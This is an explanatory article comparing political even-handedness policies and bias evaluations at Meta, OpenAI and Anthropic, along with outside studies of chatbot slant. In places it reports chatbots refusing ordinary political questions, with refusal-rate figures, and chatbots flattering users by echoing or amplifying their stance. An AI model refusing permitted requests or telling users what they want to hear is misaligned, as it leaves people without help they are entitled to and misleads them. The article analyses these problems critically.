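# Political even-handedness policies and bias tests at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

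## The charge of left-leaning chatbots and the rules the companies wrote

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI, the assistant built into WhatsApp and Instagram, all use LLMs. People sometimes ask these chatbots about political topics such as abortion, immigration or taxes, and each company has to decide how its chatbot should answer. During 2025 all three companies wrote down their decisions and published figures on how well their models followed them.

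They did so during an American dispute over "woke AI", the charge, made mainly by conservatives, that developers' training choices give chatbots a progressive slant. In July 2025, the president took up the charge in an order on which LLMs federal agencies may buy.

Two examples come up often. In early 2024, Google's Gemini image generator produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, which The Verge attributed to a filter setting. The other example is the hypothetical question of whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person (refer to them as the wrong gender) to stop a nuclear war. Critics shared replies in which a chatbot answered no or avoided choosing, and took them as a sign of absurd priorities. OpenAI (2025) later included a version of the question in its rulebook, with a plain "Yes" as the correct reply.

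Examples like these are weak evidence of how often a chatbot slants its answers, because an LLM can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and people share strange replies more than dull ones. They are more useful as a reminder that the fault can have different sources, such as a filter added to an image generator or what a model learned in training.

### How a slant gets into a model

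Developers build a chatbot in stages, and a political slant can enter at any of them. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Along with grammar and facts, it learns which arguments usually go with which subjects. If one side of an issue has written more of the text, or more of the polished text, the model will tend to use that side's framing as the default.

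After pre-training, many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The raters' political views can affect this training. If most of them find a liberal essay on gun control more reasonable than a conservative one of equal quality, the model learns that preference, even though nobody at the company chose it.

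Companies write rules partly to keep such judgements consistent. When OpenAI (2024) published the first draft of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, it planned to give the text to the researchers and data labelers who produce RLHF data. But rules can introduce their own slant. Under a ban on hateful content, someone has to decide which statements about immigration or gender count as hateful, and Americans on the left and the right disagree about that.

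A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A company can rewrite it without retraining the model. System prompts can "appreciably influence" how even-handed a model is, according to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025).

The source of the slant determines who is responsible for it. A developer inherits a slant that comes from the internet and has to correct it, but introduces the slant itself if it comes from the raters and the rules, as the "woke AI" critique alleges. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the post that launched its Llama 4 models, Meta attributed the lean to "the types of training data available on the internet" but offered no measurement in support. The same post describes three further rounds of training after pre-training, any of which could add or remove a slant, so Meta's explanation is at best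 incomplete. Both explanations could also be true.

### Meta: both sides of a contentious issue

Meta's statement is the shortest of the three, a single section near the end of a long technical announcement. Meta said it was well known that all leading LLMs have had problems with bias and that they "historically have leaned left when it comes to debated political and social topics". It aimed to remove bias from its models and to have Llama understand and "articulate both sides of a contentious issue". It wanted Llama to answer more questions, respond to different viewpoints without passing judgement, and stop favouring some views over others. Most of the progress it reported concerned refusals, in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Meta added that it had more work to do.

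In its statement, Meta did not define bias, give sample answers or distinguish questions of fact from questions of value. Presenting "both sides" is a workable standard for a dispute over tax rates, but on whether vaccines cause autism it risks false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. Meta's section does not cover that case. Meta also did not explain what it had changed in training to make Llama 4 more balanced than Llama 3, so outsiders can check the result but not the method.

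### OpenAI: no agenda

OpenAI has written far more and has revised it several times. The May 2024 draft already contained a default headed "Assume an objective point of view", which called for neutral language, the strongest reasoning behind each significant perspective, and attention in proportion to each view's support. A second default, "Don't try to change anyone's mind", told the assistant to inform rather than influence. Its sample dialogue reads oddly now, because when a user insists that the Earth is flat, the approved reply, after one mention of the scientific consensus, is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. OpenAI itself seems to have been uneasy about this. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), it asked for public feedback on that principle in particular, citing the risk of reinforcing misinformation and the difficulty of determining what is factual.

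OpenAI's "economic blueprint" for American AI policy at first called for models to be "politically unbiased by default", but a revised draft dropped the phrase, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model*. A spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI was streamlining the document and pointed to the Model Spec for its commitment to objectivity.

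In February 2025 OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec and grouped its rules on contested subjects under the heading "Seek the truth together". The company announced the change in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) as a defence of "intellectual freedom", meaning that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion, provided the model does not cause significant harm.

The new section opens by prohibiting the assistant from trying to influence users, openly or subtly, "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". OpenAI said this could include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, selectively emphasizing or omitting certain viewpoints, and refusing to engage with controversial topics. Including refusal was a change of approach, since a cautious developer might have considered it neutral.

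Next comes the objectivity default, which depends on the kind of question:

- On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should rely on evidence and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support.
- On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give context (laws, social norms, varying cultural perspectives) without taking a stance.
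- On fundamental human rights violations, such as genocide or slavery, it should clearly state that they are wrong.

When a subject has several reasonable perspectives, OpenAI wanted the assistant to give the strongest argument for each, with space in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". When a subject has no valid opposing perspective, the assistant should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality". These provisions guard against false balance, and Meta's statement has no equivalent. But it can be hard to decide which category a subject belongs in. Many people on both sides of the abortion debate, for example, regard it as a question of fundamental human rights, either the woman's or the fetus's. OpenAI gave clear examples of each category but no test for the cases in between. It conceded that the principle may be controversial, because the assistant may stay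 neutral on things that some people consider morally wrong.

The sample answers show OpenAI's concern. When a user asks whether it is okay to celebrate Independence Day, the approved reply is "Absolutely!" with some warm words about history and family. The rejected reply goes on to discuss the nation's unfinished work for marginalized communities, and OpenAI objects in a note that this implies there is a correct approach. The rejected answers in the section that have a recognisable political leaning are mostly progressive.

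Two further OpenAI rules widen what users can ask for. Under the first, the assistant should generally agree to present perspectives from any point on an opinion spectrum. One example is an argument that Stalin was a good leader, with a reminder of the millions of deaths. Someone who writes that taxes are bad and asks the assistant to change their mind should get an argument for taxes. Under the second rule, "No topic is off limits", the assistant should never avoid a subject solely because it is sensitive. OpenAI used Tiananmen Square as an example and rejected both an outright refusal and a tourist-guide description that leaves out the 1989 massacre.

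Objectivity, however, is only a default. OpenAI ranks every instruction by authority and gave this one "user" rank, so both users and developers (the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models) can override it. A partisan chatbot built on an OpenAI model can therefore comply with the Model Spec. In OpenAI's example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the correct reply is "No", followed by reasons. OpenAI acknowledged that the user may not know that anyone has changed the default.

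OpenAI defended this arrangement in its July 2025 post *Intellectual freedom by design*. The post described objectivity as the starting point and said users could adjust tone and style with controls that "don't change the facts". OpenAI also reported holding feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. It promised new bias tests modelled on everyday use, saying that few people ask ChatGPT multiple-choice political questions.

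By October 2025, OpenAI (2025) had tightened the override. That month's text keeps the structure of "Seek the truth together" but adds that where people expect objectivity, especially in ChatGPT itself, the assistant must not let third-party customization introduce biases or omissions that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. Under another new provision, the assistant may explain that a discredited theory has no factual support but should not offer "blanket condemnation or try to persuade the user", which restores some of the spirit of the 2024 draft. A new list of "red-line principles" bars the use of OpenAI's models for manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes.

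Under the same list, OpenAI's customization, personalization and localization of ChatGPT and its other consumer products should never override any principle that ranks above "guideline", the lowest level of authority. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes this as a commitment never to use system messages, OpenAI's term for system prompts, to "intentionally compromise objectivity" in products like ChatGPT. The commitment matters because a system message is the easiest place for a company to insert a political instruction, and users normally cannot see it.

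The pledge has gaps. It exempts localization for legal compliance, so a national law could still change the answers. OpenAI encourages businesses that use its models to follow the same principles but does not require it. The rule that no topic is off limits is only a guideline, so the pledge does not strictly cover it, although the separate ban on steering partly overlaps with that rule.

The March 2026 post is also somewhat at odds with the July 2025 one. OpenAI explained there that only explicit instructions can override truthfulness and objectivity, and that if a user wants "a different factual stance", asking for it openly keeps the shift visible. On that reading, a user's instructions can change the facts in an answer, or at least which facts the model asserts. OpenAI also described the whole document as a target, usually no more than three months ahead of how its models behave.

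Later revisions appear to have left the political provisions mostly unchanged. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an update in December 2025, chiefly about teenagers, and another on August 18, 2026, which clarified how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. The August update is relevant to politics because many political questions assume a disputed claim, but neither entry mentions a change to the objectivity default.

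### Anthropic: equal service to opposing sides

Anthropic set out its rules in November 2025. Its central term is even-handedness, which means giving opposing political requests help of equal depth, willingness and quality. Anthropic listed the behaviour it wants from Claude on its own platforms:

- avoid unsolicited political opinions and lean towards balanced information;
- stay accurate and comprehensive on any topic;
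- make the best case for most viewpoints when asked;
- represent multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking;
- prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones;
- engage respectfully with a range of views, and generally avoid unsolicited judgement or persuasion.

The item on making the best case includes a standard, the Ideological Turing Test. A model passes if it can describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. This is stricter than listing arguments for and against. A summary of the case against abortion that mentions only religious doctrine would fail, because many opponents of abortion would say it leaves out their main reason. The word "most" in the same item implies exceptions, which Anthropic did not list.

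Anthropic uses two tools to move Claude toward these behaviours. One is character training, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards answers closer to a set of written traits. Anthropic has trained models on politically relevant traits since early 2024, well before Meta's statement or OpenAI's rewrite. It writes the traits in the first person. In one, Claude tries to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. In another, it discusses subjects such as abortion rights, gun control and immigration without expressing personal opinions. In a third, on cultural change, it respects "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints".

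Some of the traits conflict with the newer list. Claude should not "generate rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views" or that people could use for political ads or propaganda. But the best case for a viewpoint is political rhetoric, and a user can paste it into a campaign leaflet. Whether such rhetoric is allowed depends on the word "unduly", which Anthropic did not define. Another trait discourages Claude from suggesting that a person needs to change their mindset, which may be hard to reconcile with accuracy when the person is wrong about a fact. Anthropic called the process experimental and said it regularly revises the traits.

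Anthropic's other tool is the system prompt on Claude.ai, which in November 2025 included instructions to follow the listed behaviours. Anthropic found that these instructions could make a substantial difference but warned that the method is not foolproof. The instructions apply only on Anthropic's own platforms. Developers who reach Claude through the API, the interface for building other products, do not have to follow the standards and can configure the model to reflect their own values within Anthropic's usage policy. OpenAI's position is similar, in that it promises balance in its own chatbot but lets customers build partisan products.

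### Should taxes on the wealthy go up?

The question of whether to raise taxes on the wealthy shows where the three companies' ideals overlap and where they differ. Meta's statement puts the most weight on answering at all, so a model that declines has failed in the most obvious way. A good answer lays out both sides and does not scold the person for asking. Meta gave no guidance on how long each side's case should be or how much weight to give the evidence.

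OpenAI used this question as an example in the Model Spec. The approved answer of February 2025 says that higher taxes can pay for public services such as healthcare and education, and that some proponents consider them fairer. It then gives objections, including weaker investment and the movement of wealth to countries with lower taxes. It ends by naming the considerations to balance, without giving a verdict. OpenAI wanted to prevent steering, so even a polite reply would break the rule if it left out capital flight, as would one that openly endorsed the tax.

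Anthropic's ideal also applies to that exchange, but its distinctive requirement matters only when two people ask for opposite things. Suppose one user wants a persuasive essay for the tax increase and another wants one against it. Each essay may be one-sided, because the user asked for that. The fault would be a difference between the essays that neither user could detect alone, such as three detailed paragraphs for one user and a few bullet points for the other.

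The approaches differ more when the evidence is one-sided. If most research suggests that a particular tax cut for high earners would not pay for itself, OpenAI's rule of proportion would give the minority view less room in a general answer. Anthropic asks for accuracy too, but it also looks for similar "strength of evidence" in the replies to two opposing requests, which an honest model may be unable to provide.

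## How the three companies tested their own models

All three companies tested their own models and published results, but outsiders can check some of these tests far better than others. Meta released three figures without describing its method. OpenAI described its method and gave sample questions. Anthropic released its full set of prompts and its instructions for scoring the answers.

### Meta's three figures

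In the April 2025 post that launched Llama 4, Meta reported three results:

- Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3.
- The proportion of "unequal response refusals" was below 1% on a set of debated questions. Meta did not define the phrase, which presumably means answering one side of an issue and refusing the other.
- Llama 4 responded with a "strong political lean" half as often as Llama 3.3, and about as often as Grok, the chatbot from xAI.

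The two refusal figures measure only whether Llama answers, so a model could do well on both and still give a one-sided answer every time. The figure for political lean is the most relevant to the "woke AI" charge, but Meta gave no absolute rate. Its description would fit a fall from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. Meta also did not explain who or what judged the lean, or whether the remaining lean was to the left or the right. The comparison with Grok helps only readers who already know how far Grok leans. The post includes no prompts, so nobody outside Meta can repeat the tests.

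### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, drawn from US party platforms and cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five questions: one neutral, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged one from each side. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged liberal question includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". OpenAI deliberately made the charged questions harder than what most people type.

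To score the answers, OpenAI used a model grader, an LLM that scores another model's answers against written instructions. The grader was GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI checked it against reference answers that it had written to illustrate the Model Spec's idea of objectivity. The grader looks for five kinds of bias, which OpenAI calls axes:

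- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms, beyond disagreeing about facts. Putting the user's phrase in scare quotes is an example.
- **User escalation:** echoing the political stance in the question and amplifying it.
- **Personal political expression:** presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** emphasising one legitimate viewpoint or leaving out others when the user did not ask for a single side.
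- **Political refusals:** declining a political question without a reason that the Model Spec accepts.

Each answer receives an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Even the reference answers score above zero. OpenAI reported "worst-case scores" of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, two of its older models, and said the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. An average score of 0.1 does not mean that 10% of answers are biased, since the same average could come from a few very slanted answers or many slightly slanted ones.

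OpenAI's models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Across the models, charged liberal questions reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. This fits the claim that chatbots lean left but does not prove it, because the overall score measures the amount of bias, not its direction. A model would score badly whether it agreed too eagerly with an angry liberal or scolded one. Agreement is the likelier explanation, since OpenAI found that escalation (amplifying the user's stance) was one of the common faults and that invalidation (dismissing the user's view) was rare.

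OpenAI also applied its method to a representative sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses that have nothing to do with politics, so the percentage depends heavily on the share that are political.

If 100 of a million responses were biased, the overall rate would be 0.01%. The rate among political responses would be 0.1% if 100,000 of the million were about politics, but 10% if only 1,000 were. OpenAI acknowledged that its low rate partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions, but did not give the political share of its traffic.

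Anthropic's usage figures give a rough idea of what that share might be. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues during one recent week. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the share at about 10% on Election Day. If 5.75% of ChatGPT's responses were political, OpenAI's estimate would mean that fewer than one in 500 of those responses were biased. That rate is still low, but it is a rough figure because Claude's users may differ from ChatGPT's and a conversation can contain many responses. It would also be an average over mostly calm questions, and OpenAI's test found more bias in answers to heated ones.

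### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's test uses paired prompts, two requests on the same issue from opposing political sides. Anthropic had used a manual version since February 2025, and in November it published an automated one with 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task. Some prompts ask for a persuasive essay or an evaluation of the evidence, and others ask for a funny story with a political point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on even-handedness, opposing perspectives and refusals.

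Anthropic's technical notes, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, explain how the main score works. The grader compares both answers and has three options: the first is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. It judges arguments on evidence and persuasiveness, and explanations on comprehensiveness, clarity and accuracy. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader assigns a probability above 0.5 to "similarly helpful", and the published score is the percentage of such pairs.

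| Model | Even-handedness | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | Lowest reasoning setting, no system prompt |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | Reasoning on, own system prompt |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | Reasoning off, Claude.ai system prompt |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | Reasoning off, Claude.ai system prompt |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | Low reasoning setting, no system prompt |
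| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Own system prompt |

Like OpenAI's score, this one does not measure which side the model favours. Llama 4 treated the two sides unequally in about a third of the pairs, but its score would be 66% whether it favoured liberals in all of those pairs or favoured each side in half of them.

Differences in the test settings also make close comparisons risky. Claude ran with a system prompt containing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. Anthropic used system prompts where they were publicly available and acknowledged that such differences might affect the results. In its summary, Anthropic described Sonnet 4.5 as similar to Gemini, which scored three points higher, but more even-handed than GPT-5, which scored five points lower. Claude's instructions could account for some of the gap with GPT-5, although Gemini scored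 well without any.

On Anthropic's measure of opposing perspectives, Opus 4.1 scored 46%, Sonnet 4.5 35%, Grok 4 34% and Llama 4 31%. Anthropic first published a score of 28% for Sonnet 4.5, which put it behind Grok 4 and Llama 4, and corrected the figure eleven days later.

It is debatable whether a higher score on this measure is better. The grader rates each answer from 1, a clear and confident argument, to 5, an answer with so many qualifications that its position is hard to make out. Ratings of 4 and 5 count towards the score. Some qualification is welcome in a general answer about gun control, but in a persuasive essay it may mean that the model did not fully carry out the user's request.

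In Anthropic's test, Grok 4 refused almost no prompts, Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% and Opus 4.1 refused 5%. Llama 4 had the highest rate, at 9%, which seems to contradict Meta's figure of below 2%. Both figures could be correct, since many of Anthropic's prompts ask the model to argue for a position or joke about it, and a model may decline those more often than plain questions. The two companies may also have counted refusals differently. Anthropic's scale runs from literal compliance to "unhelpful non-compliance", so an evasive answer could count as a refusal, while Meta did not define the term. Without Meta's prompts, it is impossible to tell whether the figures conflict.

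### How far to trust a model grader

Model graders make tests of this size affordable, but a grader could be politically biased or give higher scores to answers written in its own style. To check for this, Anthropic had other models grade a sample of the same answers. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time. Human raters agreed with each other 85% of the time in a similar comparison.

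Much of the 92% agreement could arise by chance, because most pairs are even-handed. Two graders who each rated a random 90% of pairs even-handed would still agree 82% of the time. Anthropic therefore also reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.55 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 0.76 between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic described both values as moderate and considered the human comparison a better guide.

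The graders also ranked the models in a broadly similar order. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave even-handedness scores that had a correlation of 0.86. But with only six models in the comparison, an outlier like Llama 4 can greatly affect the correlation.

The two graders also disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic read the disputed answers and reported in an appendix that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and that people disagree about it. GPT-5 also accepted some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one had clearly better arguments and evidence. Claude marked such pairs as uneven, and its verdicts seem closer to Anthropic's definition of even-handedness. Still, Llama 4's 66% depends on the choice of grader more than any other score in the table does.

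None of these checks compares the model graders with people. Two model graders can agree because both are right or because they learned the same assumptions from similar text. A stronger check would have liberal and conservative raters judge the same pairs, to see whether either group consistently disagrees with the graders.

### One pair of answers under both tests

OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests can give opposite results for the same answers. In an invented example, one user asks a chatbot for the best arguments for school vouchers, which give parents public money to spend on private schools, and another user asks for the best arguments against them. The first user gets four well-organised paragraphs with research findings and a concrete example, while the second gets three short bullet points, all accurate.

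OpenAI's grader scores each answer on its own. Neither answer dismisses the user, amplifies charged language, offers the model's own opinion or refuses. Each covers only one side, but this does not count as asymmetric coverage because the user asked for one side. Both answers should score close to zero, which is a good result. Anthropic's grader compares the two answers and fails the pair because the supporter received stronger evidence and a more persuasive case.

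Now suppose both users get four strong paragraphs, but each answer begins with the chatbot saying that it shares the user's view and that the other side does not care about children. Anthropic's grader should rate the answers as similarly helpful and pass the pair, but OpenAI's should mark both down for personal political expression and user escalation.

GPT-5 could therefore score 89% on Anthropic's test and still have low bias scores on OpenAI's. OpenAI's method is better at detecting when a chatbot openly takes sides or flatters its user, while Anthropic's is better at detecting when it puts more effort into one political side's requests than the other's.

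### Objections to the tests

Each company chose its own questions and its own definition of bias, and each benefits from a good result. OpenAI also wanted an evaluation it could use to "test and train" its models. If a developer trains a model to do well on a test, the score can improve more than the model's everyday behaviour does.

Anthropic has the best reply to this objection. It published its prompts and grading instructions, encouraged others to rerun the test, and reported that two competitors scored higher than its own models. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) also named three outside organisations that were working with the company on a wider review of freedom of expression, including political conversations. A drawback of publishing a test is that the prompts can end up in the training data of later models. OpenAI published its definitions, sample questions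 and a simplified version of the grader's instructions, which is enough to build a similar test but not to repeat the original. Meta does not address the objection in its post.

The tests also cover a narrow range of politics. Anthropic focused on current US debates and gave every topic equal weight, regardless of how much voters care about it. OpenAI began with US English and said early results suggested that the main kinds of bias were consistent across regions, but it gave no figures for other countries. A model could be balanced between Democrats and Republicans and still handle Indian or Brazilian politics badly.

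Real conversations are also longer than the ones in these tests. Anthropic scored single answers to short prompts, which it acknowledged as a limitation. A chatbot that starts out balanced but gives way when the user complains repeatedly would pass. OpenAI's sample of real traffic may include such conversations, but its published scores come from its prepared questions. OpenAI also left out answers that depend on web search, where the choice of sources can introduce a slant. This omission matters most around elections. In Anthropic's tests, two Claude models used web search for more than 90% of questions about the 2026 midterms.

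In *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, written for the technology site Ars Technica, Edwards (2025) argued that none of OpenAI's five axes measures whether an answer is accurate. In his view, the test has little to do with the truth-seeking that OpenAI promises and instead rewards a model for sounding less like an opinionated person. He also argued that what OpenAI calls bias looks more like sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and that OpenAI never defines "bias" or specifies who wrote the prompts.

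The complaint about the definition goes too far, since the five axes are a working definition, even if they list symptoms rather than a cause. OpenAI's post also contains a reply to the main argument: a response can be slanted "even when individual facts are correct", through what it emphasises or leaves out. Tone and coverage are therefore worth measuring. But Edwards is right that measuring them is no substitute for checking accuracy, because a calm, balanced answer with a false statistic could score well on all five axes.

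Anthropic's rubric does somewhat better here because it lists accuracy as a criterion for explanations and reputable statistics as a criterion for arguments. But the grader only compares the two answers with each other, so a pair with equally poor evidence could still pass. And where the evidence strongly favours one side, the rubric can reward false balance.

### Anthropic's later scores

Meta's figures for Llama 4 and OpenAI's for GPT-5 date from 2025. Anthropic has since reported even-handedness scores for newer Claude models, mostly in system cards, which describe a model's tests at release. In April 2026, it reported scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

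In the June 2026 system card for Sonnet 5, the model scored within about a percentage point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic had changed how it graded answers in unusual formats, which slightly altered the scores of older models, so a one-point difference between two system cards may mean nothing. All three models were more even-handed when they reasoned before answering, whereas in 2025 Anthropic had found no significant benefit from reasoning.

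Opus 5 followed in July. Anthropic reported that it was more even-handed than Opus 4.8, especially on requests to argue for a position, such as persuasive essays. Opus 4.8 had more often treated one side more fully or added disclaimers to only one of the answers. On Claude.ai, Opus 5 acknowledged opposing perspectives 75.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic presented this as an improvement, though some users who wanted a one-sided essay may disagree.

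In September, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt and reported 98.3% even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The increase in even-handedness came from requests for funny stories with a political argument and requests to convince the user of a position. These results are more informative than those for Claude.ai because they show what the model does without instructions to be even-handed.

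Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated September 22, describes the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. Anthropic's October 14 post on the midterms reported an even-handedness score of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. The site checked five Anthropic pages and did not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that result.

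If Anthropic used the same 1,350 pairs, a score of 99% means about 14 failures. With so few, the test can hardly distinguish one strong model from another. Harder tests, such as long arguments in which the user keeps pushing for agreement, would show further progress more clearly.

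## What outside tests and users found

OpenAI and Anthropic used LLMs to grade political answers. Three political scientists, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University, had people grade such answers instead. Journalists and other researchers have since tested chatbots with short questions, writing tasks, paired prompts and political quizzes. Their results differ on how far chatbots lean and, for Grok, in which direction.

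### What American readers noticed

In a study published in May 2025, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall put 30 political questions to 24 LLMs from eight companies. They showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 evaluations, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Raters compared two answers at a time. They said which one was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias, as Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*.

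Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) reported that raters perceived a left lean in nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats in models from seven. The perceived slant was four times as large for OpenAI's models as for Google's, which raters on average could not distinguish from neutral. Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* reported that OpenAI's o3 came across as left-leaning on 27 of the 30 topics.

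The Democrats' ratings are the strongest part of this evidence, because if only Republicans had noticed a slant, they might just have disliked the answers. It also helps that most of the questions depend more on values than on facts. For example, when asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba gave an answer that supported abolition on the grounds that executions leave no second chance. The answer omitted victims' families and deterrence, and raters considered it left-leaning.

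When the researchers told the models to take a neutral stance, raters perceived less slant and thought the answers were better. Raters were also more likely to trust neutrally worded answers, although Republicans' interest in using the models rose only modestly. So the models could already write answers that people accepted as balanced, but often didn't by default. However, the neutral answers contained more words like "complex" and "careful", which can make an answer sound balanced without adding arguments. Hall acknowledged that an answer can seem neutral to users and still be wrong.

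The team repeated the exercise in late summer 2025. Hall wrote in *AI's Political Architecture* that raters found every major model except Gemini noticeably left-leaning, and that Grok had the largest left slant. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted.

Hall also argued that companies should not grade themselves, partly because LLMs' judgements of political slant often differ from Americans' judgements. This criticism applies directly to the model graders at OpenAI and Anthropic, although both companies gave their graders more detailed instructions than simply to find slant. Hall disclosed that Meta pays him to advise it on unrelated matters.

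Both rounds of ratings came before OpenAI and Anthropic published their evaluations in the autumn, so the ratings are most useful as a baseline for judging later models.

### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

In June 2026, The Washington Post put political questions to six models and checked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both (*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased? We tested them*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43% and gave both sides in the other 57%. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still gave left-only answers more often than right-leaning ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. The Post did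 not test a Meta model.

The percentages correspond to 30 questions per model, so a single answer changes a score by more than three points. The instructions matter even more. The Post told the models to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade level, which few users would do. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication that removed these conditions one after another:

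| Conditions | GPT-5.5: left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8: left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No added instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No added instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row leaves out questions where most of a party's voters reject the answer the Post assigned to their side. One such question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. A model's answer of no is little evidence of left-wing bias, since most Republicans would agree.

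The 30-word limit is a weaker excuse for one-sided answers, because Gemini included both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit. The limit shows which arguments a model drops first, and GPT-5.5 usually dropped the conservative ones.

Mentioning both sides is also a weak test of even-handedness, because a model could do so every time and still always favor the left-wing policy. The replication therefore included a stricter score. On the remaining questions, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned at least somewhat left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. Most of GPT-5.5's left-leaning answers were moderate, and the scorers classed only 10.5% of its answers as solidly left.

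Two newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic did this scoring, with some checks by hand, so Hall's objection to model graders applies here too. The post's author is openly hostile to President Trump's campaign against "woke AI", so the finding that ChatGPT still leans left is more credible because it runs against the author's argument.

### Writing about the Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a study of Sweden's September 2026 election, had much less alarming results. The researchers combined 107 political issues with 77 writing tasks, such as opinion pieces, speeches and social media posts, and wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of each request. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the GPT model behind ChatGPT, each received 24,717 Swedish prompts, about 148,000 in total.

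A model graded each text on a scale from wholly in favour of the proposal to wholly against it. When asked neutrally, GPT wrote mostly balanced or ambivalent texts on 77 of the 107 issues, far more than any other model. Claude did so on 31 issues, and on 21 it wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour of the proposal.

For 97 of the issues, the researchers compared the models' average positions with those of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were too small to be statistically significant. In a Chalmers University of Technology press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma said that the models could not be said to support any party.

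That conclusion is fair, but the method makes a party preference hard to detect. The scale runs from -2 to +2, and every party's position on an issue is one or two points from zero. A model that wrote only perfectly balanced texts would score zero, so it would be between one and two points from every party. The study's average distances all fall in that range, from 1.45 to 1.92.

A model that argues for whatever the user proposes would also look politically mixed, and the results on gender show signs of this. The five models other than Grok leaned towards both a progressive proposal to introduce a third legal gender (average +0.83) and a conservative proposal to repeal Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (average +0.79).

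Grok's answers were more consistent. They were against the third gender (-0.46) and strongly in favour of the repeal (+1.92). They were also more favourable than the other models' answers to deportations, a burqa ban and prison sentences for children.

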